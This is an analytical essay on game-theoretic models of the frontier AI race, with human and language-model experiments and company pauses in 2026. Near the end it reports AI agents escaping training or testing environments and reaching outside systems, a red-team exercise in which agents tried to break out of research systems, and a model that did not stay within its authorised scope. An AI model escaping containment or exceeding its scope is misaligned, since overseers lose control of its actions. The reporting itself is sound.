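*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that can each cause a catastrophe and shows why the assumption about their combined danger matters. The labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time.

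Each lab has a "hurdle", the reduction in danger it requires before it will accept one more month of delay. With N labs, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is now the prize's share of the industry's total value. In the main version, the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs, N. Each lab therefore causes only 1/N of the danger and ignores the rest when choosing its speed. An extra lab reduces that fraction and adds a rival to take the prize from, so the hurdle rises.

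| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth lab raises the hurdle further but changes nothing else, because the labs have already reached the model's limit of 95 per cent. The direction of these results is more informative than their size, because Gan took the figure of 75 per cent for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research.

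Gan also considers a version in which each lab moving at a given pace adds a fixed amount of danger, which no longer shrinks as others enter. As labs are added, the prize also becomes harder to win and a smaller part of the industry's value. The formula gives hurdles of 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Each of five labs is therefore as reckless as each of two, but their combined hazard is two and a half times as large. In the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five, total risk rises with every lab added, although he doesn't claim that this holds in general.

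Polborn's result is about how reckless each player is. If AI systems can fail separately, the total danger could rise as the number of developers grows, even if each developer becomes more careful.

The number of labs also affects how rivals respond to restraint. UChicago Harris reports that competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, when one lab slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps without winning the prize. Any prize is enough with two labs, but it must be more than 3 times that value with three labs and more than 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. A larger slowdown can work better. In the three-lab case, if one lab almost stops capability research, its rivals cut the share of their computing power that they spend on it from 50 to 35 per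 cent.

In this model, the number of labs would not affect their speed if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them closer to danger, so they would slow to the pace that maximises their joint profits. The public information in Armstrong and colleagues' model is different, because teams know each other's capabilities but can't use them. Gan acknowledges that real releases come with a delay, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could use whatever labs publish.

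### How much trust five developers need

Extra developers can also make restraint harder because each one must trust more rivals. In the two-developer stag hunt from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, and the chance of losing control is 20 per cent. A developer should then stop if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. The following extension to five developers is an illustration that isn't from the post. It assumes that all developers that race are equally likely to be first, that only the first AI matters, and that the chance of losing control stays at 20 per cent however many race.

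| Rivals that race | Payoff from stopping | Payoff from racing | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −2.60 | −1.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −2.60 | −2.07 | 0.53 |
| 3 | −2.60 | −2.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −2.60 | −2.28 | 0.32 |

One racing rival is enough to expose everyone to doom, so stopping is the better choice only when all four rivals stop. Suppose that each stops with probability q, independently of the others. If j of them race, joining them gives the developer a 1/(j + 1) chance of being first. Being first instead of losing is worth 2 if the AI stays under control, which has a probability of 0.8, so the gain from racing is 1.6/(j + 1). The developer should stop when

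q⁴ × 1.00 ≥ 4q³(1 − q) × 0.80 + 6q²(1 − q)² × 0.53 + 4q(1 − q)³ × 0.40 + (1 − q)⁴ × 0.32.

At q = 0.8, the left side is 0.410 and the right side is 0.420, so racing is still slightly better. The two sides are equal when q is just above 80 per cent. The same calculation puts that point at 65 per cent for three developers, 75 for four and 91 for ten.

The uniform equilibria are joint restraint and joint racing, whether there are two developers or five, and restraint still requires only that the risk of losing control exceed 10 per cent. The main effect of adding developers is that a smaller doubt about each rival is enough to make restraint fail, which a list of equilibria would not show.

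Nearly all of this increase arises because the chance that every rival stops is the product of the separate chances that each one does. At the break-even point, that combined chance is 44 per cent with one rival and about 42 per cent with four. If the four rivals could only all stop or all race, a developer would need to be only 24 per cent sure that they would stop. That is less than it needs with a single rival, because a developer racing against four others has little chance of winning. An agreement that takes effect only if everyone joins could therefore help five developers more than it helps two, provided that it tied their decisions together.

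### More teams in the same market

The evolutionary race of Han and colleagues also has a version in which N teams compete at once. This isn't the same as having more developers in the population, most of whom never meet in a given race. If k of the N teams play Safe and nobody monitors them, the payoffs in each round are

Safe: b/(k + s(N − k)) − c

Unsafe: s·b/(k + s(N − k)).

As in the two-team race, b is the market that the teams share and c is each Safe team's cost of safety. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the payoffs are:

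| Choices | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| All Safe: each team | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| One Unsafe: the Unsafe team | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| One Unsafe: each Safe team | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| All Unsafe: each team | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Five careful teams lose money in every round because the market is no larger than it was for two. If the market grew with the number of teams, so that it was always worth 2 per team, each team would earn 1.0 if all played Safe and 2.0 if all played Unsafe, for any N.

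A fixed market matters most in a long race, where income from each round outweighs the final prize. Developers then earn more from joint safety only if private risk exceeds Nc/b, which is 0.5 for two teams and 0.75 for three. With four or more teams, they never earn more from it, even if every Unsafe team is certain to lose everything. Joint safety then makes no profit, so developers could afford it only if it cost less or customers paid more for it.

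In a short race, the level of private risk above which joint safety is better for developers stays at 0.33 for any number of teams. But the other cutoffs rise:

| Teams in the race | Joint safety is a Nash equilibrium above | Imitation favours Safe above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Han and colleagues derive the last column, 1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)). They attribute the increase to larger groups being more likely to contain an Unsafe team, which then wins. The middle column, 1 − 1/(sN), follows from their payoffs without assuming that teams imitate each other. When all teams are Safe, each gets one Nth of the prize, but a lone Unsafe team takes all of it, so switching to Unsafe becomes more tempting as N grows.

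Going from two teams to five raises the Nash cutoff by 0.20 and the imitation cutoff by 0.16. Safety would therefore be harder to sustain in larger races even among developers who calculate rather than imitate. A Nash model with more than two players also accounts for narrower leads, fragmented resources and the need to trust several rivals at once, so none of these effects requires an ecosystem model. With five teams, imitation adds a prediction mainly between 0.87 and 0.94, where joint safety and joint racing are both equilibria and imitation favours racing.

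## Experiments with people and language models

Equilibrium and imitation sometimes predict different behaviour in the same race, and experiments can show which prediction is closer. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this directly by having pairs of strangers race each other online for money. Their model predicted that nearly everyone would choose Unsafe when the risk was low or moderate, and hardly anyone would when it was very high, but participants chose Unsafe more than half the time at every level of risk.

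### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant played one race as a company with a single competitor.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Players also earned points each round. Against a rival who chose Safe, a player earned 1 point for Safe or 2.4 for Unsafe. Against a rival who chose Unsafe, a player earned 0.6 points for Safe or 2 for Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

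A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was a fixed cap (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none, however often they had played Unsafe.

After each round, players could see both sides' choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. They knew the rules and had to pass a comprehension test before starting.

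### What calculating players would do

The simplest benchmark allows only two strategies, Always Safe and Always Unsafe. If p is the cap, a player can expect these payoffs over an average race:

| Player | Rival | Expected payoff | p = 10% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 50 + 9 × 1 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 9 × 0.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
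| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Joint safety is an equilibrium when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), which means the cap p must be at least about 51.5 per cent. Joint racing is an equilibrium when 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, which means p must be at most about 92.1 per cent. Only joint racing is an equilibrium below the first threshold, both are between the two, and only joint safety is above the second.

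At the 10 per cent cap there is no dilemma, because two racing players earn slightly more than two safe ones. The 60 and 90 per cent caps both produce stag hunts, in which a player should choose Always Safe only if the rival is likely enough to do the same. The required likelihood is at least 68 per cent at the 60 per cent cap, but only 3 per cent at the 90 per cent cap.

People can also respond to what a rival does, so Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies. One is conditional safety, used in earlier models, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival. The other is aggressive copying (their term is Conditionally Antisocial Safe), which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. With all four strategies available, the equilibria at the 10 and 60 per cent caps consist of Always Unsafe and aggressive copying, and players using these strategies race constantly when they meet.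 At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to use conditional safety.

Always Safe is never part of an equilibrium here, because an aggressive copier can beat it by playing Unsafe once, gaining half a step, and then playing Safe until the end. At the 90 per cent cap, the Unsafe move carries an average setback risk of about 12 per cent but raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 97.

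Conditional safety succeeds at 90 per cent partly because a player that loses can't suffer a setback. Against an Always Unsafe rival, a conditionally safe player falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so it misses the prize but still earns 16.6. A second Always Unsafe player would tie with the rival and expect only 6.8.

The same payoffs can be used to work out the equilibria at caps the researchers didn't test. Two Always Unsafe players are in equilibrium at caps up to about 76 per cent, and two conditionally safe players at caps from about 65 per cent. Both pairs are in equilibrium between those values, so the theory doesn't predict which will occur. Neither of the higher caps in the experiment falls in that range, so the benchmark predicts a complete change from racing to restraint.

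But that prediction depends on the short list of strategies. Suppose both players have been Safe for four rounds at the 90 per cent cap, and one then plays Unsafe from the fifth round, the first after which the game can end, until it does. The rival can respond with Unsafe but can't recover the lost half step. The player who switched first has only a few Unsafe rounds that count towards the risk, and has an expected payoff of 64.5 instead of 59. Staying Safe throughout is therefore not an equilibrium of the full game at any of the three caps. Calculating players would choose some Unsafe play at 90 per cent, although the four-strategy model can't be used to work out how much.

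### What participants did

The results did not support either of the two main predictions the researchers registered before collecting data. They had predicted that people would play Safe more often at the 90 per cent cap than at the 60 per cent cap, and that people who liked taking risks would behave differently from those who didn't.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time on average at the 60 per cent cap and 56.4 per cent at the 90 per cent cap. Given the size of the groups and the variation within them, a true difference of more than about 7 percentage points is unlikely. The four-strategy benchmark predicts that the rate falls from nearly 100 per cent at the lower cap to nearly zero at the higher one.

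To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race. The options ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points. These choices did not predict how often people played Unsafe.

The first results had differed from the model's predictions, partly because many people opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival, so the researchers revised the model and recruited another group with a lower risk cap of 10 per cent. This group played Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time. The difference from the other two groups is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that control for participants' sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. About 69 per cent of the later group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a 60 per cent cap and 43 per cent of the group with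 a 90 per cent cap. The small effect of risk may therefore partly reflect who took part.

### Responding to a rival, and falling behind

Participants did respond to each other. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. For a player who would otherwise have been equally likely to choose either action, that raises the chance of Unsafe from 50 to about 65 per cent. (This is for a player whose own last move was Safe. The estimate is larger after an Unsafe one.)

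The evidence is weaker in the analysis the researchers planned in advance, where the same move raises the chance from 50 to only 57 per cent. The p-value, the probability of an effect at least this large arising by chance if there were no real effect, is 0.057. This analysis includes a term for each pair's general tendency to play Unsafe. Two strangers would have little reason to play alike at the start, so the term may absorb part of a response that built up during the race. People probably copied their rivals' moves, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

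*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is named after a different result, which has weaker evidence. In one version of the regression, a player a full step ahead has a 43 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe where a level player would have a 50 per cent chance (p = 0.048). When the researchers leave out each player's first move, the p-value rises to 0.113. The effect applies only when both players have just played Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, and in a simpler regression without these distinctions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe a little more often.

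A second analysis of the same data in *Humans Are More Diverse* uses a machine-learning method to predict each choice from the state of the race. The rival's previous action accounts for 48 per cent of the method's predictive weight and the gap between the players for 14 per cent. Even with all the information, the method predicts individual choices only slightly better than chance.

Players who fall behind might also choose Unsafe because only winners can suffer a setback. Unsafe always earns 1.4 points more in the round, so a calculating player who is certain to lose should choose it at every cap. The experiment can't distinguish this motive from fear of losing. The same choice would be riskier in the race of Han and colleagues, where a losing developer can still suffer a setback.

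Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these findings about the course of the race as exploratory, because they looked for them only after their main predictions failed. They also warn that one player's move depends on everything both players did before, so the regressions don't isolate the effect of a single move.

### Imitation or error?

To interpret the results, the researchers used an evolutionary model with the same four strategies. In its main setting, the strength of selection β is 2, so when two players compare results, a player who earned even 10 points less is almost certain to copy the other's strategy. With this setting, the model produces the predictions mentioned earlier of 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 per cent Unsafe play at the three caps. These nearly match the four-strategy Nash benchmark, so modelling imitation under strong selection changes the predictions very little.

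The prediction is wrong about both the amount of Unsafe play and where behaviour changes. It shows a large change between 60 and 90 per cent, where people didn't change at all, and almost no change between 10 and 60 per cent, where they changed a little.

To fit the data better, Fernández Domingos and Han reduce β to 0.01 and raise the mutation rate from 2 to 5 per cent. A player who sees someone earn 10 points more then adopts that person's strategy with a probability of 52.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the choice were random. They report that this version reproduces the direction of the differences between groups. But they chose these settings after seeing the data, to match three numbers, two of which are nearly equal. They had also already changed the set of strategies to fit what people did.

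Any model with enough randomness would come closer to people's behaviour. If the four strategies were equally common, exactly half of all moves would be Unsafe, and participants at the two higher caps chose Unsafe only 6 percentage points more often than that. The kind of imitation in the model also could not have happened during the experiment, because each person played a single race and never saw what other pairs earned. At most, people brought habits they had learned by imitation elsewhere.

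An alternative is quantal response equilibrium, which keeps the reasoning of Nash equilibrium but allows for mistakes. Players choose better options more often instead of always choosing the best one. In the usual version, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(λu_i) / Σ_j exp(λu_j),

where u_i is the expected payoff of option i and λ measures how accurately players choose. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows their choices approach a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs u take account of the mistakes that rivals make, and everyone's expectations about those mistakes are correct.

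The formula for copying in the evolutionary model has the same form as the one for quantal response equilibrium. In both, a larger difference in payoffs makes the option with the higher payoff more likely, and a single number sets how strongly. But an imitator compares its own payoff with another player's, while a player in a quantal response equilibrium compares the payoffs of the options open to it. Because the formulas are so similar, a good fit with weak selection is poor evidence for imitation in particular.

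Quantal response doesn't necessarily fit the data either. The last column below shows its predictions for the choice among the four strategies, with λ set to 0.05 for illustration.

| Cap | Participants | Imitation with strong selection | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% | 91% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% | 61% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% | 34% |

The prediction for 60 per cent is close, but people responded much less to risk than this version predicts. Assuming more error would bring all three predictions nearer to 50 per cent.

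It may matter where the mistakes occur. People might have a sensible plan and make errors in individual rounds, or expect their rivals to. Suppose a player expects a rival to toss a coin in every round. The four strategies then have these expected payoffs:

| Strategy | Share of Unsafe moves | p = 10% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 0% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Always Unsafe | 100% | 107 | 48 | 12 |
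| Conditional safety | 43% | 36 | 29 | 25 |
| Aggressive copying | 57% | 84 | 59 | 44 |

Always Unsafe is the best plan at the 10 per cent cap. Aggressive copying is best at 60 and 90 per cent, because it always finishes level or half a step ahead while taking only about half the maximum risk. Players who expected erratic rivals would therefore have had good reason to race more at the lowest cap and to behave the same way at the two higher ones. The participants' behaviour fits this pattern, although those at 10 per cent were far from always choosing Unsafe. The match could be a coincidence, since participants responded to each other and had many more than four possible plans.

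Fernández Domingos and Han did not fit a quantal response model, so it remains an untested alternative to their model. An experiment could distinguish the two by having people play many races against new opponents and showing only some of them what other pairs had earned. If people imitate, the two groups' choices should increasingly differ, which quantal response gives no reason to expect.

### Older experiments on patent races

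Quantal response models have had some success in describing how people behave in races without a safety choice. Economists have long studied patent races, in which firms spend money to be first to invent something. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, had people play a race with no fixed end and several prizes. In theory, small changes in the rules should have decided whether competition lasted or one firm became permanently dominant. Players' strategies were far less sensitive to the rules than that, and in most versions one player came to dominate. A quantal response version of Markov perfect equilibrium, in which plans depend only on the current state of the race, described their behaviour well.

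*Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008), an earlier version of that work, reports that players invested most when they were close together. It attributes this largely to the quantal response mechanism and little to rivalry as such. Closeness also makes the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model most dangerous, but there the cause is fully rational teams cutting safety to keep a lead.

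People in patent race experiments tend to invest less when they fall behind. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), players chose no, low or high investment in each round, and could learn from a rival's research only if both were investing. In equilibrium, tied players both invest heavily, while a player two or more steps behind stops investing and the leader continues at a low level. Participants' average investment followed the same order, highest when players were tied, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. Their choices moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of each session, after they had some practice, which participants in the AI race did not get.

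The difference from the AI race probably comes from the payoffs. Investment in a patent race costs money, and a follower who loses gets nothing back. In the AI race, Unsafe play immediately pays more and carries no risk for the loser. Whether a laggard becomes reckless or gives up may depend less on how people feel about losing than on who bears the loss from a failed attempt to catch up. This is hard to judge for AI companies, because a laggard must spend enormous sums to continue but may save money by testing less.

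The results for leaders are less consistent. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a well-known model in which leaders invest more than followers, and found that they did so only when the followers were far behind. The gap between players mostly did not affect investment in the way the model predicted. Tied players did invest more near the end, but investment generally rose with progress, so the increase may not have happened for the reason the theory gives.

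Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose their research spending separately or together, an option similar to joint restraint. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started at different positions, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. The AI race gives players a similar incentive to stop cooperating late, because a few Unsafe rounds near the end bring much of the advantage with little of the risk. A safety agreement may therefore hold for years and still be weakest near the end, when it matters most.

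In their review of experiments on contests, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take greater risks when doing so improves their relative performance, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes more of the prize. The last finding agrees with the race models, in which developers take more care when the prize is shared more evenly. They also note that the results depend on the rules of the contest and on whether people have won or lost before.

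### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a larger team that includes both researchers had language models play the AI race game. The team first asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions about the game, because a model can name a valid move without understanding it.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
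| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model got the rules right but mostly could not apply them over time. Its choices also depended on how the team presented the game. When the team replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's choices only if P meant Safe, although the rules and payoffs were the same either way.

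Seven other models then played the two-player race against copies of themselves. The detailed audit covers only Qwen, so it is unclear how well these models understood the game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe 54 per cent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

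For five of the models, the team gives results for whole races at each level of risk, with 20 players in each group:

| Cap | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk increased. People hardly did, and the two GPT models showed no steady response. None of the five showed the sudden change that the evolutionary model predicts when the risk is between 60 and 90 per cent.

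Claude Opus 5 did switch suddenly from Unsafe to Safe, but at a lower level of risk. It nearly always played Unsafe at the 10 per cent cap and almost never at 90, and its overall average of 33 per cent implies that it rarely did so at 60 either. A player would do this if it assumed its rival would always make the same choice. Two safe players earn 59 and two racing players earn 68(1 − p), so joint safety is better once the cap exceeds about 13 per cent. The assumption would be reasonable for a model playing against its own copy, though not for a company facing a competitor. The study doesn't show whether Opus reasoned this way.

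Even models with an average rate of Unsafe play similar to the human average did not behave like a group of people. The team compared the first five rounds of every player's race with eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human participants, while every Opus race matched one of two, and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races matched none. A model can therefore match people's average rate of Unsafe play and still be a poor substitute for them in an experiment.

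The team also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16.2, 26.8 and 21.9 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 per cent, so neither model showed a steady effect of adding competitors. A larger group shares the same market in these races, as in the N-team version of the model by Han and colleagues, so adding rivals also changes the round payoffs. There were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk, and no matching races with two companies. The results are therefore not enough to choose between theories in which extra developers add danger and those in which they bring more care.

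These findings are weak evidence about how AI companies behave. Telling a model that its company's executive liked or disliked risk changed its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured liking for risk made almost no difference to how they played. The models seem to have treated the description as an instruction, so a researcher could obtain almost any level of caution by rewriting a sentence. A company faces pressure from investors, debts, customers and staff who disagree with each other, and rewording a prompt doesn't change that pressure.

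### Conditions that the experiments leave out

None of these experiments includes a disaster that harms every player, the danger at the centre of most arguments about racing to superintelligence. A small change to the AI race experiment would add one: a single setback could wipe out both players' earnings. A player who lost the race would then no longer be safe. At the 90 per cent cap, conditional safety would earn only about 1.7 against an Always Unsafe rival, while racing would earn 6.8. It would be an equilibrium for both players to race at every cap, and at 90 per cent it would also be an equilibrium for both to play conditional safety. The 90 per cent condition, where the four-strategy model now predicts restraint, would become a stag hunt, and the experiment could test whether people trust each other enough to hold back.

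All the AI race experiments with people also had only two players per race. The theory's most disputed predictions are about larger groups. One is that five developers need more confidence in each rival than two do. Online races with three or four players each would be enough for a first test. Researchers would have to hold each player's round payoffs constant as the group grew, to separate the effect of trust from that of a smaller market share.

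Finally, the participants were members of the public, with an average age of 28. Each made about nine or ten decisions, with at most two minutes for each, and a setback cost them no more than a few pounds. Executives who choose how fast to develop AI have advisers, reputations and far more time, and some believe that a mistake could kill them. Professional experience could make them better at foreseeing a rival's response, or more used to winning by taking risks. An experiment with managers from technology companies could show whether they respond to rivals more than to danger, as members of the public seem to, but it could not reproduce the stakes of real decisions about AI.

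## What AI companies have done under competition

Participants in laboratory experiments don't answer to investors, regulators or staff, so the behavior of real companies is a separate test of the models. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training while their rivals remained free to continue. A game in which racing is always the best choice can explain the withdrawn promise, but it does not easily explain the pauses.

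### How long a lead lasts

Public rankings suggest that AI developers usually hold the lead only briefly, whereas in many race models the first to finish wins a prize far larger than anything a runner-up can earn. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score per AI model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

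The lead passes between companies less often than the seven-week median suggests, because the median counts changes of model, and the new leader is often from the same company as the old one. In Epoch AI's table of scores, OpenAI led from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 until at least the middle of June 2026, except for about three weeks in November and December when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Globaia, which charts the same index, counts 12 changes between companies since March 2023, though its figure for the top score doesn't match Epoch AI's.

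The leading companies' models have very close scores. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scores 161.0. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 0.3-point gap equals about a week of progress. The gap is also much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

Other developers are months behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. An Epoch AI study from October 2025 had put the lag at three months. Epoch AI compares the gap in points to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch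 AI reports that every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States.

New competitors can still get close to the leader. Muse Spark, the first of a new line of models from Meta, scored 154.6 on its release in April 2026, about three months of progress behind. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that military spending and governments' wish to rely less on foreign suppliers could bring in more developers. It calls its conclusions speculative, and it counts access to money and computing infrastructure among the main barriers. It also says smaller competitors have a better chance in the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it than in the race to build the most advanced AI.

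The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's edge has really shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. The percentages mean little because the index has no natural zero, so adding 100 to every score would shrink them without changing the gaps. The $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 is better evidence for his conclusion, because investors backed the company although it had no clear lead. Even so, some of them may be betting that Anthropic will be the one winner.

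Short leads today also don't rule out a decisive lead later. Many people in the industry expect AI to take over much of AI research, which might let one company get far ahead of the rest. If so, the rewards for leading a ranking in 2026 are a poor guide to what a company could gain from a decisive lead.

Close competition has two opposing effects on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity. The leader is more careful when several companies can prosper, because losing hurts less and enmity falls, but it is less careful when rivals are close behind, because its lead shrinks. These effects can cancel out. If the lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the safety level stays at 0.25. Frequent changes of leader alone therefore cannot show whether the race is becoming safer.

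### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions promised to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying a dangerous model only when the company has a significant lead over its competitors. A related clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

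Both clauses make a company's caution depend on its rivals, just as a player's best response often depends on other players' choices. If racing were a dominant strategy, a developer would have no reason to stop even with a large lead, so the commitment Anthropic kept doesn't fit that game.

This is a weak test, however. When the best models are about a week apart, Anthropic may seldom have a significant lead, and a company gives up nothing by making a promise it never has to keep. The change may also have had causes other than competition. A company might drop a promise because it can't measure whether its safeguards are adequate, or because its lawyers worry that it could break a public commitment.

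### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some AI training after their AI agents got out of training or testing environments and reached outside systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI said it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

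OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and repaired the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training resumed on 1 October. At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

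Anthropic's next delay was longer. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model.) He said no safety incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei expects smaller research projects, which are continuing, to make up for some of the delay but by no means all.

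How far these pauses set companies back is uncertain. If scores on Epoch AI's index rise 14 points a year, 11 days of progress is worth about 0.4 points and six weeks about 1.6 points. Both are more than the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, so either delay could make a company lose first place. The actual setbacks were probably smaller, since other work continued during the pauses. OpenAI describes its September pause as having a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

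Anthropic's shares rose by 16 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article. But a broker also began recommending the shares that day, and an index provider added them to its index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. If rivals didn't know about the delay, it could not have persuaded them to slow down, so it looks more like private caution than an attempt at joint restraint.

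### Why a company might pause alone

In a game where racing is the dominant strategy, a developer that pauses alone loses something and gains nothing. The pauses therefore count against that game, unless pausing was itself a way to win. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI's September pause was more like a pit stop, in which one driver stops for repairs while the others can keep racing. Drivers who care only about winning also make pit stops, so that pause may be consistent with the game.

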